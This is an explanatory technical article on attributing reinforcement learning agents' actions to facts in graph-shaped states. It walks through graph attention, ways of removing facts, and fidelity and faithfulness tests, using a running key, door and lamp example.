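# Attributing reinforcement learning agents' actions to parts of a graph or relational state

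## Agents, graph-shaped states and what an attribution claims

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, picks an action, and gets a numerical reward and a new situation. Over many steps it learns to pick actions that bring more reward. Some agents receive the situation as an image, some as a fixed list of numbers, and some as a graph or a list of facts such as "the player has the key". For agents that receive facts, attribution is the attempt to work out which facts led to a particular action.

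*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the standard terms. The *state*, s, is the information the agent has at one moment, and an *action*, a, is one of the moves open to it. The *policy* π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in a given state; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The *return* is the total reward from some moment onwards, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. The *value* V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

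In most modern agents, neural networks compute these numbers, so the value is an estimate that can be wrong. Many agents learn both a policy and a value estimate. The facts that make "unlock door" likely may differ from those that make the state look promising, so anyone asking for an attribution has to say which output they mean. The policy's probability for the action is the relevant output for the question "why did it do that?"

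### One scene, four descriptions

Suppose a player in a game holds a key, the door is locked, and there is a lamp in the hall. As pixels, this scene is a grid of colour values, and only whichever patch shows the key corresponds to it. As a feature vector, it is a list with one slot for each thing the designer chose to record, which might be (1, 1, 1) for "has key", "door locked" and "lamp in hall". The vector is compact but rigid, because a second door needs a new slot and a network built for three inputs cannot take four.

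As a knowledge graph, the scene is three triples, each stating one fact as subject, relation and object: (player, has, key), (door, is, locked) and (lamp, in, hall). In a drawing of the graph, subjects and objects are nodes, and relations are labelled edges between them. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), the candidate version of a web standard for such data, defines a graph as a set of triples. Removing one triple therefore gives a different graph and, for an agent, a different state.

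The same facts can also be written as the logical atoms has(player, key), locked(door) and in(lamp, hall). In *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023) define an atom as a predicate applied to terms, and a fact as an atom without variables. Unlike a triple, which always joins two things, an atom can take one argument or three. Atoms can also carry probabilities. Delfosse and colleagues' system, NUDGE, computes a probability for each atom about the objects that a detector finds in an image. In their example, the probabilities are 0.8 for type(obj1, agent), 0.6 for type(obj2, enemy) and 0.3 for closeby(obj1, obj2), where the last depends on the distance between the two objects.

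### Agents that receive graphs

Many of the early cases come from text adventures. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) presents HEX-RL, an agent that builds its own graph as it plays games such as *Zork*. A language model answers questions like "What am I carrying?" from the game's text, and the answers become triples. HEX-RL then sorts the triples into four sub-graphs: attributes of objects, things the player has, things in the room, and the rest, mainly locations. The extraction makes mistakes, which Peng and colleagues count among the causes of bad explanations. Because the agent acts on its graph, an attribution can correctly identify the triple behind an action even when that triple is false in the game. Text games have since been used to test language models, and *TALES* (2025), a newer suite of such games, reports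 scores for models such as Claude Fable 5.

Graph states are still used in control problems. Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues (2025), in *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, trained an agent to defend a simulated computer network. Each host is a node with three features (its subnet, its number of open ports, and a flag for malicious files), and each edge holds the number of open connections between two hosts. The policy scores every action on every host, plus a few network-wide actions. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The trained policy also runs on networks with more or fewer user machines, which a policy with a fixed-length input cannot do.

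Lai, Go and colleagues (2025) tested *RoboBallet*, which coordinates robot arms in a shared workspace, with up to eight arms and 40 tasks. Its graph has nodes for robots, tasks and obstacles, and edges for their relative positions and orientations. The network learns the relation between a robot and a task once and reuses it for every such pair. Obstacle nodes have no features, so the policy gets all its information about an obstacle from the edges between it and the robots. An attribution method that scored only node features would therefore assign no importance to any obstacle, even when an arm swerves to avoid one.

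*Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) represents power lines as nodes and joins two lines wherever they meet at a substation. This reverses the more obvious graph, in which substations are nodes and lines are edges. Each of 20 lines has its own agent. The graph network matters a good deal to the result. Without it, the grid survived an average of 785 time steps in the test episodes, compared with 647 under a policy of doing nothing.

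The same physical system can be represented by different graphs, so an attribution always depends on the choice of graph. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) tried several graphs of the same small grid with the same training method, and a compact graph of substations did better than more detailed ones. "Line 7 mattered" can refer to the score of a node in one graph and of an edge in another, and in a third graph no single element may represent the line.

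### How a graph network computes

*Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026), a paper on automated planning, gives the practical reason for using graph networks: the number of facts that can be true grows with problem size, so the network must accept inputs of any size. A graph network does this by applying the same small functions at every node. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) describes the computation in three parts. Every node starts with a vector of numbers. In each layer, a node aggregates its neighbours' vectors, for example by summing them, and combines the result with its own vector to get a new one. After the last layer, a readout function turns the node vectors into the output, such as action probabilities or a value. With two layers, a node's vector can depend only on nodes up to two edges away.

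A graph attention layer replaces the plain sum with a weighted one. In the version of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, the new vector of node i is

$$h_i' = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} W h_j$$

where j runs over the neighbours of i and i itself. The vector h_j is node j's current one, and W is a learned matrix, the same for every node. (A fixed nonlinear function usually follows the sum.) The attention weights α_ij come from a softmax over learned scores e_ij:

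$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

The three facts about the key, the door and the lamp are few enough for a calculation by hand, but the graph needs one adjustment first. In the knowledge graph as written, the facts share no nodes. Player–key, door–locked and lamp–hall are separate components, so no message passes between them however many layers the network has, and only the readout combines them. We therefore give each fact its own node (K for the key, D for the door, L for the lamp) and link every node to the other two. We assume that W h_j is a single number, 1 for K, 2 for D and 0 for L, and that the score of a pair is the sum of its two numbers. The update of K is then calculated as follows.

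| Node j | W h_j | Score e_Kj | exp(e_Kj) | Weight α_Kj | α_Kj W h_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (key) | 1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| D (door) | 2 | 3 | 20.086 | 0.665 | 1.330 |
| L (lamp) | 0 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.090 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1.575, which is K's new number. The lamp (L) has a weight of 0.090 but adds nothing to the sum, since its own number is 0. Deleting L still raises K's new number to 1.731, because the weights of K and D rise to 0.269 and 0.731. Even in one layer with three nodes, a node's weight, the term it adds and the effect of deleting it are three different quantities.

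Repeating the calculation from D or L gives the same three weights. They match exactly only because of the numbers in this example, but the shared ordering is general. In *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) proved that the original layer ranks a given set of neighbours in the same order whichever node is attending to them. Their corrected layer, GATv2, removes this restriction by changing the order of the internal operations. The network-defence agent of Sandoval and colleagues uses GATv2. Interpreting the weights of an older agent requires first checking which of the two layers it has.

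Real agents also stack layers, and often run several sets of attention weights, called heads, in parallel within each layer. Two layers of three heads give six weights for every one in the table, so "the attention weight of a fact" depends on how someone chose to summarize those six.

### Attributions, and two ways to judge them

An attribution scores each element of the state, and each score is a claim about how much that element contributed to a particular action. The elements may be nodes, edges, triples, sub-graphs or single features. The scores may come from the agent itself, as attention weights do, or from an explainer, a separate procedure applied to the agent after training.

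An attribution is a claim about one action in one state. "This agent unlocks doors when it has a key" describes the policy, and it could be true in general even if some other fact decided the action in a particular case. Likewise, a correct attribution for one door may not hold for the next. Saulières separates these kinds of explanation in his survey, counting 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain a single action and 13 that explain a sequence of actions. Of the 54 works that explain an action by the importance of its inputs, 32 produce saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over an image. These apply to agents that see pixels, so someone with a graph-based agent has far fewer methods to choose from.

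An attribution can be good in two senses, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that it is dangerous to conflate them. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to a person. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output, which for an attribution means how well the scores match what the agent's decision depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg add that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who already knew how the model decides would not need the explanation. For example, Peng and colleagues asked 40 people to compare HEX-RL's explanations with those of a text-only baseline. The participants preferred HEX-RL's explanations, which is evidence that those explanations are plausible.

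Faithfulness is harder to assess because nobody can look up the true reasons for a network's output to compare against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models. But an attribution still has implications that can be tested. For example, if it gives most of the credit to the key, the key should affect the network's output.

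### Three facts and an unlocked door

Take the scene from before as a concrete case. The state holds three facts:

- (player, has, key)
- (door, is, locked)
- (lamp, in, hall)

The agent chooses "unlock door" with probability 0.9. Which facts were responsible?

Most people would credit the key and the lock, and not the lamp. That answer is plausible and may well be faithful, depending on what the agent learned. Suppose agent A gives "unlock door" a probability of 0.9 whenever the player has a key and the door is locked, and 0.05 otherwise. Agent B trained in a game where a lamp in the hall always happened to mean a door worth opening, and it gives the action a probability of 0.9 whenever the lamp is in the hall, and 0.05 otherwise. In this state the two agents behave identically, so an attribution that credits the key and the lock is equally convincing for both, but it is false for B. Telling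 them apart requires checking how the probability responds when the facts change, for instance when the lamp is gone, and we must first decide what "gone" should mean for a graph.

The reply "the agent attended to the state" is true of both A and B. If both agents use attention layers, the softmax gives every fact in the neighbourhood a positive weight in every state, and the weights sum to one. The reply also doesn't explain why the agent unlocked the door rather than doing something else. The same pass through the network, with the same weights, assigned the remaining 0.1 of probability to other actions, such as "take lamp", so the reply would explain taking the lamp equally well.

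A more careful version names a fact. Peng and colleagues, for example, write that HEX-RL's attention points to the facts that most influenced the choice of action. With the weights in the table above, the most influential fact would be (door, is, locked). This claim can be tested, though more computation lies between a weight inside one layer and the final probability of 0.9. If the agent still chooses "unlock door" with probability 0.9 after (door, is, locked) is removed from the state, there is good reason to doubt that the fact's large weight explained the choice.

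## Setting the question: the action, the units and the meaning of removal

Most attribution methods run the policy with a fact, run it again without the fact, and compare the two outputs. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identified 26 existing methods that work this way. The methods differ in how they remove an input, which output they watch, and how they condense the results into scores. With graphs, someone also has to decide what counts as one input. Two people who make different choices can get different answers about the same action without either having made a mistake.

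### Which output to explain

The question "Why did the agent unlock the door?" may be about the probability of that action, the agent's preference for it over a named alternative, the return it leads to, or the agent's prediction of that return.

The first two can give different results in the scene with the key, the door and the lamp. Suppose the agent gives "unlock door" a probability of 0.9, "take lamp" 0.08 and "wait" 0.02. Without the lamp fact, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.01 and 0.09. The probability of unlocking stays the same, but the agent favours unlocking over taking the lamp by about 11 to 1 with the lamp fact and 90 to 1 without it. So the lamp is relevant to "why unlock the door rather than take the lamp?" but not to "why unlock the door?"

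For a softmax policy, the logarithm of this ratio equals the difference between the two actions' scores before the softmax, which makes it easy to compute. For an agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value, the matching quantity is Q(s, a) − Q(s, b). (Reinforcement learning already uses the word "advantage" for Q(s, a) − V(s), which compares an action with the policy's average and not with one alternative.)

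Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate the other targets with a small driving example. A vehicle follows road signs, each giving a direction and a distance. It meets "right, 10 miles" and then "left, 2 miles", and obeys both. Each turn costs 1 and arrival earns 10, so the return from the first junction is 8. Turning left at the first junction would also have led to the destination, by a route of the same length. For the first junction, their numbers are:

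| What the vehicle knows | Probability of turning right | Expected return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Direction only | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Distance only | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Either half of the sign is enough to determine the turn, and so raises the probability of that action, because the vehicle only ever meets two signs and either half identifies the sign. Seeing either half doesn't change the return, since both roads are equally long, but it lowers the prediction from 8.5, the average over the two junctions, to 8.

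For the expected return, Beechey and colleagues hide facts only at the junction being explained and let the vehicle see everything elsewhere. Otherwise the column would mix the effect of missing this sign with the effect of missing later ones. Doing this in larger problems takes extra training. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a value network that receives the state being explained and the set of known facts as additional inputs, so one network covers every case.

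Attributing the agent's value estimate, which is usually available, can't replace this work. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, showed that such attributions bear no relation to how the agent behaves or performs. A tic-tac-toe example in their later paper shows why. Against a perfect opponent, a perfect player draws from every position, so the predicted return is always zero and no square gets any credit for it. But the opponent's two marks get the most credit for the outcome, because the agent has to see them in order to block.

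### Which units to score

A pixel attribution can highlight the part of the image showing the key, but it can't show whether the key mattered because the player holds it or because it exists at all. Attribution over a graph can separate these two reasons if the units are fine enough.

You often can't tell from a node's score which of its relations the action depends on. Suppose a door has three relations, (door, is, locked), (door, in, hall) and (door, made of, oak), and the action depends only on the first. Deleting the door's node also deletes its three edges, and the probability of "unlock door" falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the door scores 0.8. Deleting the edges one at a time gives 0.8 for the lock and 0 for the hall and the oak. The door node would also score 0.8 for an agent that tries to unlock any door in the hall, whether or not it is locked.

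The problem is worse when objects share a node. In TextWorld, a system that generates text games for training agents, conditions such as "closed" are also nodes, joined to objects by "is" edges. *Constructing Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs from Interactive Text-based Games* (Yu, 2023) describes a graph builder that made a single "uncut" node and attached all the uncut food to it. A high score for that node would not show which food mattered, and deleting it would alter every item at once. The same builder identifies objects by their labels, so an apple on the table and another on the chair become one apple in two places, and no unit in the graph corresponds to the apple on the table alone.

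Node features raise the same difficulty within each node. In the network-defence agent of Sandoval and colleagues, one score for a host combines all three of its features. Edges can also be divided. A graph network usually handles an undirected link, such as the one between key and player, as two directed links, and removing one leaves the other working.

Coarse units reduce the number of subsets to test. Yu's TextWorld graphs average about 30 edges, which makes more than a billion possible subsets, but grouping triples into a few sub-graphs leaves few enough to test exhaustively. However, a score for "things the player has" can't separate the key's contribution from that of whatever else the player is carrying.

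Attributing an action to something absent is harder in a graph than in a feature vector. Beechey and colleagues explain an agent that plays the code-breaking game Mastermind, whose state has a slot for every guess. On the first turn, the empty slots get most of the credit for the action, which makes sense because they indicate that the game has just begun. A graph has no triple for a guess that nobody has made, so an attribution over the triples present gives the absence no score. Testing whether a missing fact drove an action requires adding the fact.

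### What removal means

What deleting (door, is, locked) from the state means to an agent depends on how its training graphs described doors. If unlocked doors simply lacked the triple, the deletion means that the door is unlocked. If the agent fills in its graph as it explores, the deletion may mean that it has not examined the lock. If every door in training carried either (door, is, locked) or (door, is, unlocked), a door with neither is new to the agent, and the agent's response to it may be arbitrary.

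Covert and colleagues list more than a dozen ways to remove an input, of which four matter most here. To compare them, consider a policy that gives "unlock door" a probability of 0.9 when the state contains both the key fact and the lock fact, and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose the door is locked in half of the states the agent visits, but in three quarters of those where the player has the key and the lamp is in the hall.

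| Treatment of (door, is, locked) | Probability of "unlock door" | Effect of the fact | States the agent never met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 0.1 | 0.8 | Yes, unless some training graphs lacked it too |
| Put a placeholder in its slot | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Yes, unless training included the placeholder |
| Substitute the lock's status from a random state | 0.5 | 0.4 | Sometimes |
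| Average over states that fit the other facts | 0.7 | 0.2 | No, if the states are real ones |

The last two rows are weighted averages: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

**Deletion** is the simplest treatment, and its risks for graph networks are well documented. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that had to detect a house-shaped pattern in a graph. The network gave "house" a probability of 0.21 when shown only the house, but 0.70 when shown a less informative part of the graph, because the house on its own looked nothing like the full graphs in training. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) notes that deleting edges that carry no useful information can also make a network fail, because the remaining graph is unlike those in training.

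Removing an edge is ambiguous even inside the network. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish deleting an edge from silencing its message. In the three-node attention example, the key's new number was 1.575. If we delete the link from the door, the softmax redistributes the door's weight between the key and the lamp, and the number becomes 0.731. Silencing the door's message leaves the other weights unchanged and gives 0.245. The two methods give exactly the same result in networks that add up messages with fixed weights, but can differ in networks that use attention or divide by the number of neighbours.

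Di Mauro and colleagues tested how the choice between silencing and deleting edges affects edge rankings in trained graph classifiers. They built one ranking with each method, then measured how far the output moved when they removed the top edges each way. In nine of 11 combinations of dataset and network, each ranking did better when tested with the method that had produced it. When they removed both directions of a link together, that held in all 11. The effect of each method also depended on which output they measured. In one combination, silencing the top edges of a fixed ranking moved the class's raw score more than deleting them did, but moved its probability less. An attribution method and its test can therefore disagree merely because their software removes edges differently.

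**A placeholder**, often zero, works only if the agent has learned to read it as "missing". Beechey and colleagues note that an agent has no reason to do so unless its training included that value. For the network-defence agent, a zero in the malicious-files flag means that the host is clean, not that its status is unknown. Covert and colleagues describe methods that train with missing inputs, but someone who receives a finished agent can't use them.

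**Substitution** replaces the removed information with values from other states and ignores the facts that remain, so it can produce contradictions. In a game where unlocking a door uses up the key, for example, it can create a state in which the door is unlocked and the player still holds the key. Substitution also requires a fixed variable whose value can be replaced. Graphs have no such variables, so the investigator must first decide which triples count as alternatives to (door, is, locked).

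**Averaging over states that fit** avoids contradictions by using only states that share the known facts. Beechey and colleagues define it as

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid C) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid C)\, \pi(a \mid s')$$

where C is the set of known facts and p(s'|C) is how often the agent, following its own policy, is in state s' when those facts hold. They prove that, of all policies that see only C, this one stays closest to the original on average, in squared error. In practice few recorded states may match a given set of facts. Wu and colleagues deal with the shortage by training a second network to complete a partial graph in plausible ways, which brings back the risk of unfamiliar states if the completions are poor.

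Averaging has a more basic drawback, which appears in the game where unlocking uses up the key. Every state with a key in hand also has a locked door, so removing the lock fact by averaging has zero effect, even if the network reads that fact and would act differently without it. Conversely, an input that the network ignores can get credit because it reveals something about an input that the network uses. Averaging measures how much a fact helps someone predict the action, whereas deletion and substitution measure what the network computes from the fact. Deletion and substitution are therefore more direct ways to find out whether an agent relies on the lamp, as agent B did, but their results should be checked for states that could not occur.

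Someone who wants to mislead can also manipulate both substitution and averages over realistic inputs. According to *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), a developer can get whatever explanation they like from substitution by changing how a model responds to unrealistic inputs, while leaving its normal behaviour intact.

### The removal table, and a second key

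With deletion as the treatment, and a policy that takes a missing fact to be false, the running example has eight cases:

| Facts left in the state | Probability of "unlock door" |
|---|---|
| Key, lock, lamp | 0.9 |
| Key, lock | 0.9 |
| Key, lamp | 0.1 |
| Lock, lamp | 0.1 |
| Key | 0.1 |
| Lock | 0.1 |
| Lamp | 0.1 |
| None | 0.1 |

Removing one fact at a time from the full state lowers the action's probability by 0.8 for the key, 0.8 for the lock and 0 for the lamp. These effects add up to 1.6, although removing all three facts together lowers the probability by only 0.8. The key and the lock raise the probability only when both are present, so removing either one eliminates the whole effect, and the sum counts it twice.

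A second key reverses the problem. Suppose the player holds a brass key and an iron key, either of which opens the door, and the lock fact is never removed.

| Keys left in the state | Probability of "unlock door" |
|---|---|
| Brass, iron | 0.9 |
| Brass | 0.9 |
| Iron | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

Now removing either key alone changes nothing, so a method that removes one fact at a time assigns neither key any importance. Removing both causes a drop of 0.8. Shapley values were designed to divide credit in cases like these, and calculating them requires every row of the table.

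### When the graph is wrong

These probabilities describe how the agent responds to the graph it receives, and that graph may not match the game. *Building Dynamic Knowledge Graphs from Text-based Games* (2019) distinguishes the full graph of everything true in the game, the part of it that the agent has seen so far, and the *belief graph* that the agent builds from what it reads. Ideally, the belief graph equals the part the agent has seen.

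Yu measured the accuracy of two graph builders with the F1 score, which is 1 when a builder finds every true triple and adds no false ones. After running unaided, the older builder scored 0.782 and Yu's own scored 0.849. The older builder had scored 0.969 on single updates to a correct graph, so building on earlier mistakes causes much of its error. In one scene, Yu's builder labelled the kitchen "livingroom", and the older builder omitted that the fridge was closed.

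Such errors affect what removal means. An agent trained on faulty graphs has probably seen graphs in which a fridge has no recorded condition, so deleting that fact may be less unfamiliar to it than to an agent trained on perfect graphs. Errors also affect how well an agent plays. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games* (Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) compares GATA, an agent that infers its graph from text, with a version that received the full true graph. On one set of cooking games, the best GATA variant earned 36% of the available points and the version with the true graph earned 95%, though part of that gap arises because the true graph includes facts about places the agent had not yet seen.

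GATA poses two further problems for removing facts. First, its belief graph consists of 98,010 numbers between −1 and 1, one for each of 10 relations between every ordered pair of 99 entities. No triple is simply present or absent, and Adhikari and colleagues did not expect the numbers to be interpretable. Second, several versions of the policy read the game's latest text alongside the graph. If that text still mentions a locked door, deleting (door, is, locked) from the graph does little, and the small effect would show only that the agent had a second source for the fact.

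As with HEX-RL, a faithful attribution can cite a false fact. If the builder records an open door as locked and the agent tries to unlock it, the accurate explanation is that the agent's graph listed the door as locked. TextWorld supplies the true graph, so an investigator can check each cited fact against it. If a high-scoring fact is false, the graph builder needs repair. If the cited facts are all true but the action is still bad, the policy may be at fault, or the graph may be missing a fact.

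## Testing whether an attribution matches the agent

Tracing a bad action to a false fact or a faulty policy works only if the cited facts are the ones the agent's decision depended on. Anyone checking this should choose the tests before the attribution method. Di Mauro and colleagues found that a ranking usually scores better under its own kind of edge removal, so a person who chooses the test last can easily pick one that favors their method.

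Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting four choices with every result: how the test removes elements, which output it measures, which class it tracks, and what counts as one element. For an agent, the class is the action being explained, and it has to stay the same throughout the test. If removing the lock fact makes "wait" the most likely action, the test still tracks the probability of "unlock door".

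### Removing the selected facts, and keeping only them

The cheapest tests need only a few extra runs of the policy. Let G be the full graph and S the set of elements that the attribution selects. F(G) is the probability of the action given the full graph, F(G∖S) is its probability after the selection is gone, and F(S) is its probability when only the selection remains. Then

$$\text{positive fidelity} = |F(G) - F(G \setminus S)|$$

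$$\text{negative fidelity} = |F(G) - F(S)|$$

Positive fidelity is large when the selected elements are necessary for the decision, and negative fidelity is small when they are sufficient for it. Delta fidelity is positive fidelity minus negative fidelity, and it should be large.

A fourth measure, unfaithfulness, compares the probabilities of all the actions:

$$\text{unfaithfulness} = 1 - \exp\big(-\mathrm{KL}(F(G)\,\|\,F(S))\big)$$

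Here F is the whole list of action probabilities. KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over actions of P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)). Unfaithfulness is 0 when the two lists are identical and approaches 1 as they diverge. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025) applied all four measures to policies for teams of robots.

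The removal table for the key, the door and the lamp supplies every number needed. If we treat all actions other than "unlock door" as one, the results are:

| Selection S | Positive fidelity | Negative fidelity | Delta fidelity | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, lock | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Lamp | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.828 |
| Key | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.828 |
| Key, lock, lamp | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

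In the lamp's row, removing the lamp leaves the probability at 0.9, so positive fidelity is 0. Keeping only the lamp lowers the probability to 0.1, so negative fidelity is 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.758, and 1 − e^(−1.758) = 0.828.

The results are reversed for agent B, which unlocks doors whenever there is a lamp in the hall. It unlocks the door with probability 0.9 when the lamp is present and 0.05 when it is absent, so {lamp} has a positive fidelity of 0.85 and a negative fidelity of 0, while {key, lock} has a positive fidelity of 0 and a negative fidelity of 0.85. The measures distinguish between two agents that behave identically in this state.

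Delta fidelity can give the same score to selections that fail for opposite reasons. The key alone gets 0 because it is necessary for the decision but not sufficient. In the example with two keys, the brass key alone also gets 0 because it is sufficient to open the door but not necessary. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) counts an explanation as faithful only if it is both sufficient and necessary, and combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero whenever either score is zero. By that standard the brass key fails and the pair of keys passes. The paper proves that even a smallest sub-graph that is enough to determine the answer can score zero, since a faithful explanation has to include every possible cause. Someone who wants a short reason may therefore need a different selection than someone who wants to know what would stop the agent.

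Unfaithfulness can penalize a good explanation of a single action. In the three-action version of the example, removing the lamp changed the probabilities of "take lamp" and "wait" but not the probability of unlocking. With all three actions counted, the unfaithfulness of {key, lock} is therefore 0.127 instead of 0.

The names also need checking, because papers define the measures differently. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), an early survey, gives one version that checks whether the predicted class changes and a more sensitive one that uses probabilities. If the predicted class stays the same but its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, only the second version registers the change. Some papers keep the sign of the change, while others take the absolute value, which hides whether a removal made the action more or less likely. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural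 Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) swaps the formulas, so "plus" refers to keeping the important part and "minus" to removing it.

### Random selections and randomized networks

Selecting all three facts gives the same fidelity as selecting only the key and the lock, so comparing fidelity is of little use unless the selections are the same size. Most attribution methods score each element, so someone has to choose how many of the top-scoring elements to select. Di Mauro and colleagues avoid relying on one cut-off by removing the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of edges, and measuring the area under the resulting curve.

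Even among attributions of equal size, a high score can be uninformative. The pair {key, lock} has a positive fidelity of 0.8, but so do {key, lamp} and {lock, lamp}, because removing either the key or the lock is enough to lower the probability to 0.1. Any two facts picked at random in this state would score the same. Only negative fidelity distinguishes the pairs, at 0 for {key, lock} and 0.8 for the others. A graph of 30 triples has 435 pairs, few enough to test them all and report how many score at least as well as the attributed pair.

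*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) used gradients to pick the most important 10% of edges for a range of graph-learning models, and compared them with randomly chosen edges. The gradient-based selections consistently beat the random ones for only a small subset of the models.

Random choices also did surprisingly well in a test of game-playing agents. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five ways of making saliency maps on four Atari games. They started from a fully scrambled screen, restored the pixels each map ranked highest, 84 at a time, and measured how quickly the agent's original action regained its advantage over the others. When they scrambled the screen with random values, random maps narrowly beat every method on two of the games. After they changed how one method, SARFA, disturbs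 the image, it beat the random maps on both. But the adjusted SARFA did only about as well as random maps when the test blacked out pixels instead of scrambling them.

Another control is to replace the agent's trained weights with random numbers and compute the attribution again. If the scores barely change, they can't reflect anything the agent learned. Huber and colleagues randomized one layer at a time, starting from the output, and most of the attribution maps changed as they should. Noise Sensitivity's maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer has the most direct influence on the action. The method adds up changes across all actions, and counting only the change for the chosen action largely fixed the problem.

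Similar scores don't always mean that a method has failed. Maps from another method, LIME, were still similar on one of three measures, probably because LIME divides a given screen into the same patches whatever the network does. A graph explainer that scores whole sub-graphs could cause the same false alarm. Passing the control is only weak evidence that a method works, and Huber and colleagues use it only to find methods that don't work at all.

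### When the agent never trained on reduced graphs

A network's erratic response to unfamiliar graphs can distort both fidelity measures. Suppose every state in training had about 30 triples. Calculating the negative fidelity of {key, lock} requires the policy's output for a graph with only two. If the probability of "unlock door" falls to 0.3, the agent may depend on some third fact, or the output may have changed because the graph is so much smaller than those in training. The error can also make a bad attribution score well, if deleting an irrelevant fact happens to produce an unfamiliar graph that changes the network's output.

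Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. They used graphs in which a known pattern determines the label, and damaged the correct explanation to varying degrees by dropping some of its edges and adding irrelevant ones. Positive fidelity should fall as the damage grows, so the rank correlation between the two should be near −1. For one common type of network, it was −0.92 on one dataset, but −0.19, 0.10 and 0.23 on the other three, where positive fidelity was almost unrelated to the quality of the explanation.

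Zheng and colleagues propose making smaller changes. For positive fidelity, they remove each selected edge with a probability of 0.1. For negative fidelity, they keep every selected edge and keep each remaining edge with a probability of 0.9. The new positive fidelity, averaged over many random draws, had correlations of −0.99 or −1.00 on all four datasets. With a second type of network, it worked on three datasets and failed completely on the fourth, as the original measure had.

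Small changes make the test understate the importance of facts that can stand in for each other. In the two-key example, the probability drops only when both keys are removed. Under the remedy, that happens in just 1% of draws, so the pair's positive fidelity is 0.008 instead of 0.8, even though these two facts matter most.

Another option is to retrain the model on reduced graphs before testing it, as *GInX-Eval* does according to Di Mauro and colleagues. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports that even light adaptation of a classifier eases the problem. But a retrained policy is not the one that took the action, and it may rely on different facts.

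### Agreement and validity

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) combine these concerns in one definition. They call an attribution faithful, for a given model and a given family of interventions, if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effects of the interventions to within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model's training covered the altered inputs, either directly or through a term in the training objective.

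Madsen and colleagues wrote the definition for language models. They trained their model to fill in hidden words, so inputs with missing words resemble its training data. Most agents have not been trained this way, so validity is the harder condition for them to meet.

An attribution needs to come with a statement of which interventions it is supposed to predict, because one set of scores may not fit them all. In the running example, scores of 0.8 each for the key and the lock match the effect of removing either one alone, but their sum is twice the effect of removing both. Scores of 0.4 each match the effect of removing both, but not of removing either one alone. No pair of scores matches all three results, and the best compromise, about 0.53 each, is off by about 0.27 for every one of them.

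Whether an intervention is valid depends on the states the agent encountered in training. If half the doors in training were unlocked, swapping (door, is, locked) for (door, is, unlocked) is valid in a state where either could occur. Deleting the triple may not be valid, because the agent may never have seen a door with neither triple. A designer training a new agent can make deletion valid by dropping random triples during training. If the agent is already trained, an investigator can search its recorded states for graphs that lack the fact.

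An attribution can meet both conditions and still mislead if a variable's label is incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of an internal variable called "sports" that also encodes gender. The score correctly predicts what happens when the variable changes, but the name describes only part of what changed. The same could happen with the learned belief graphs of text-game agents, where a number labelled "locked" may also encode something else.

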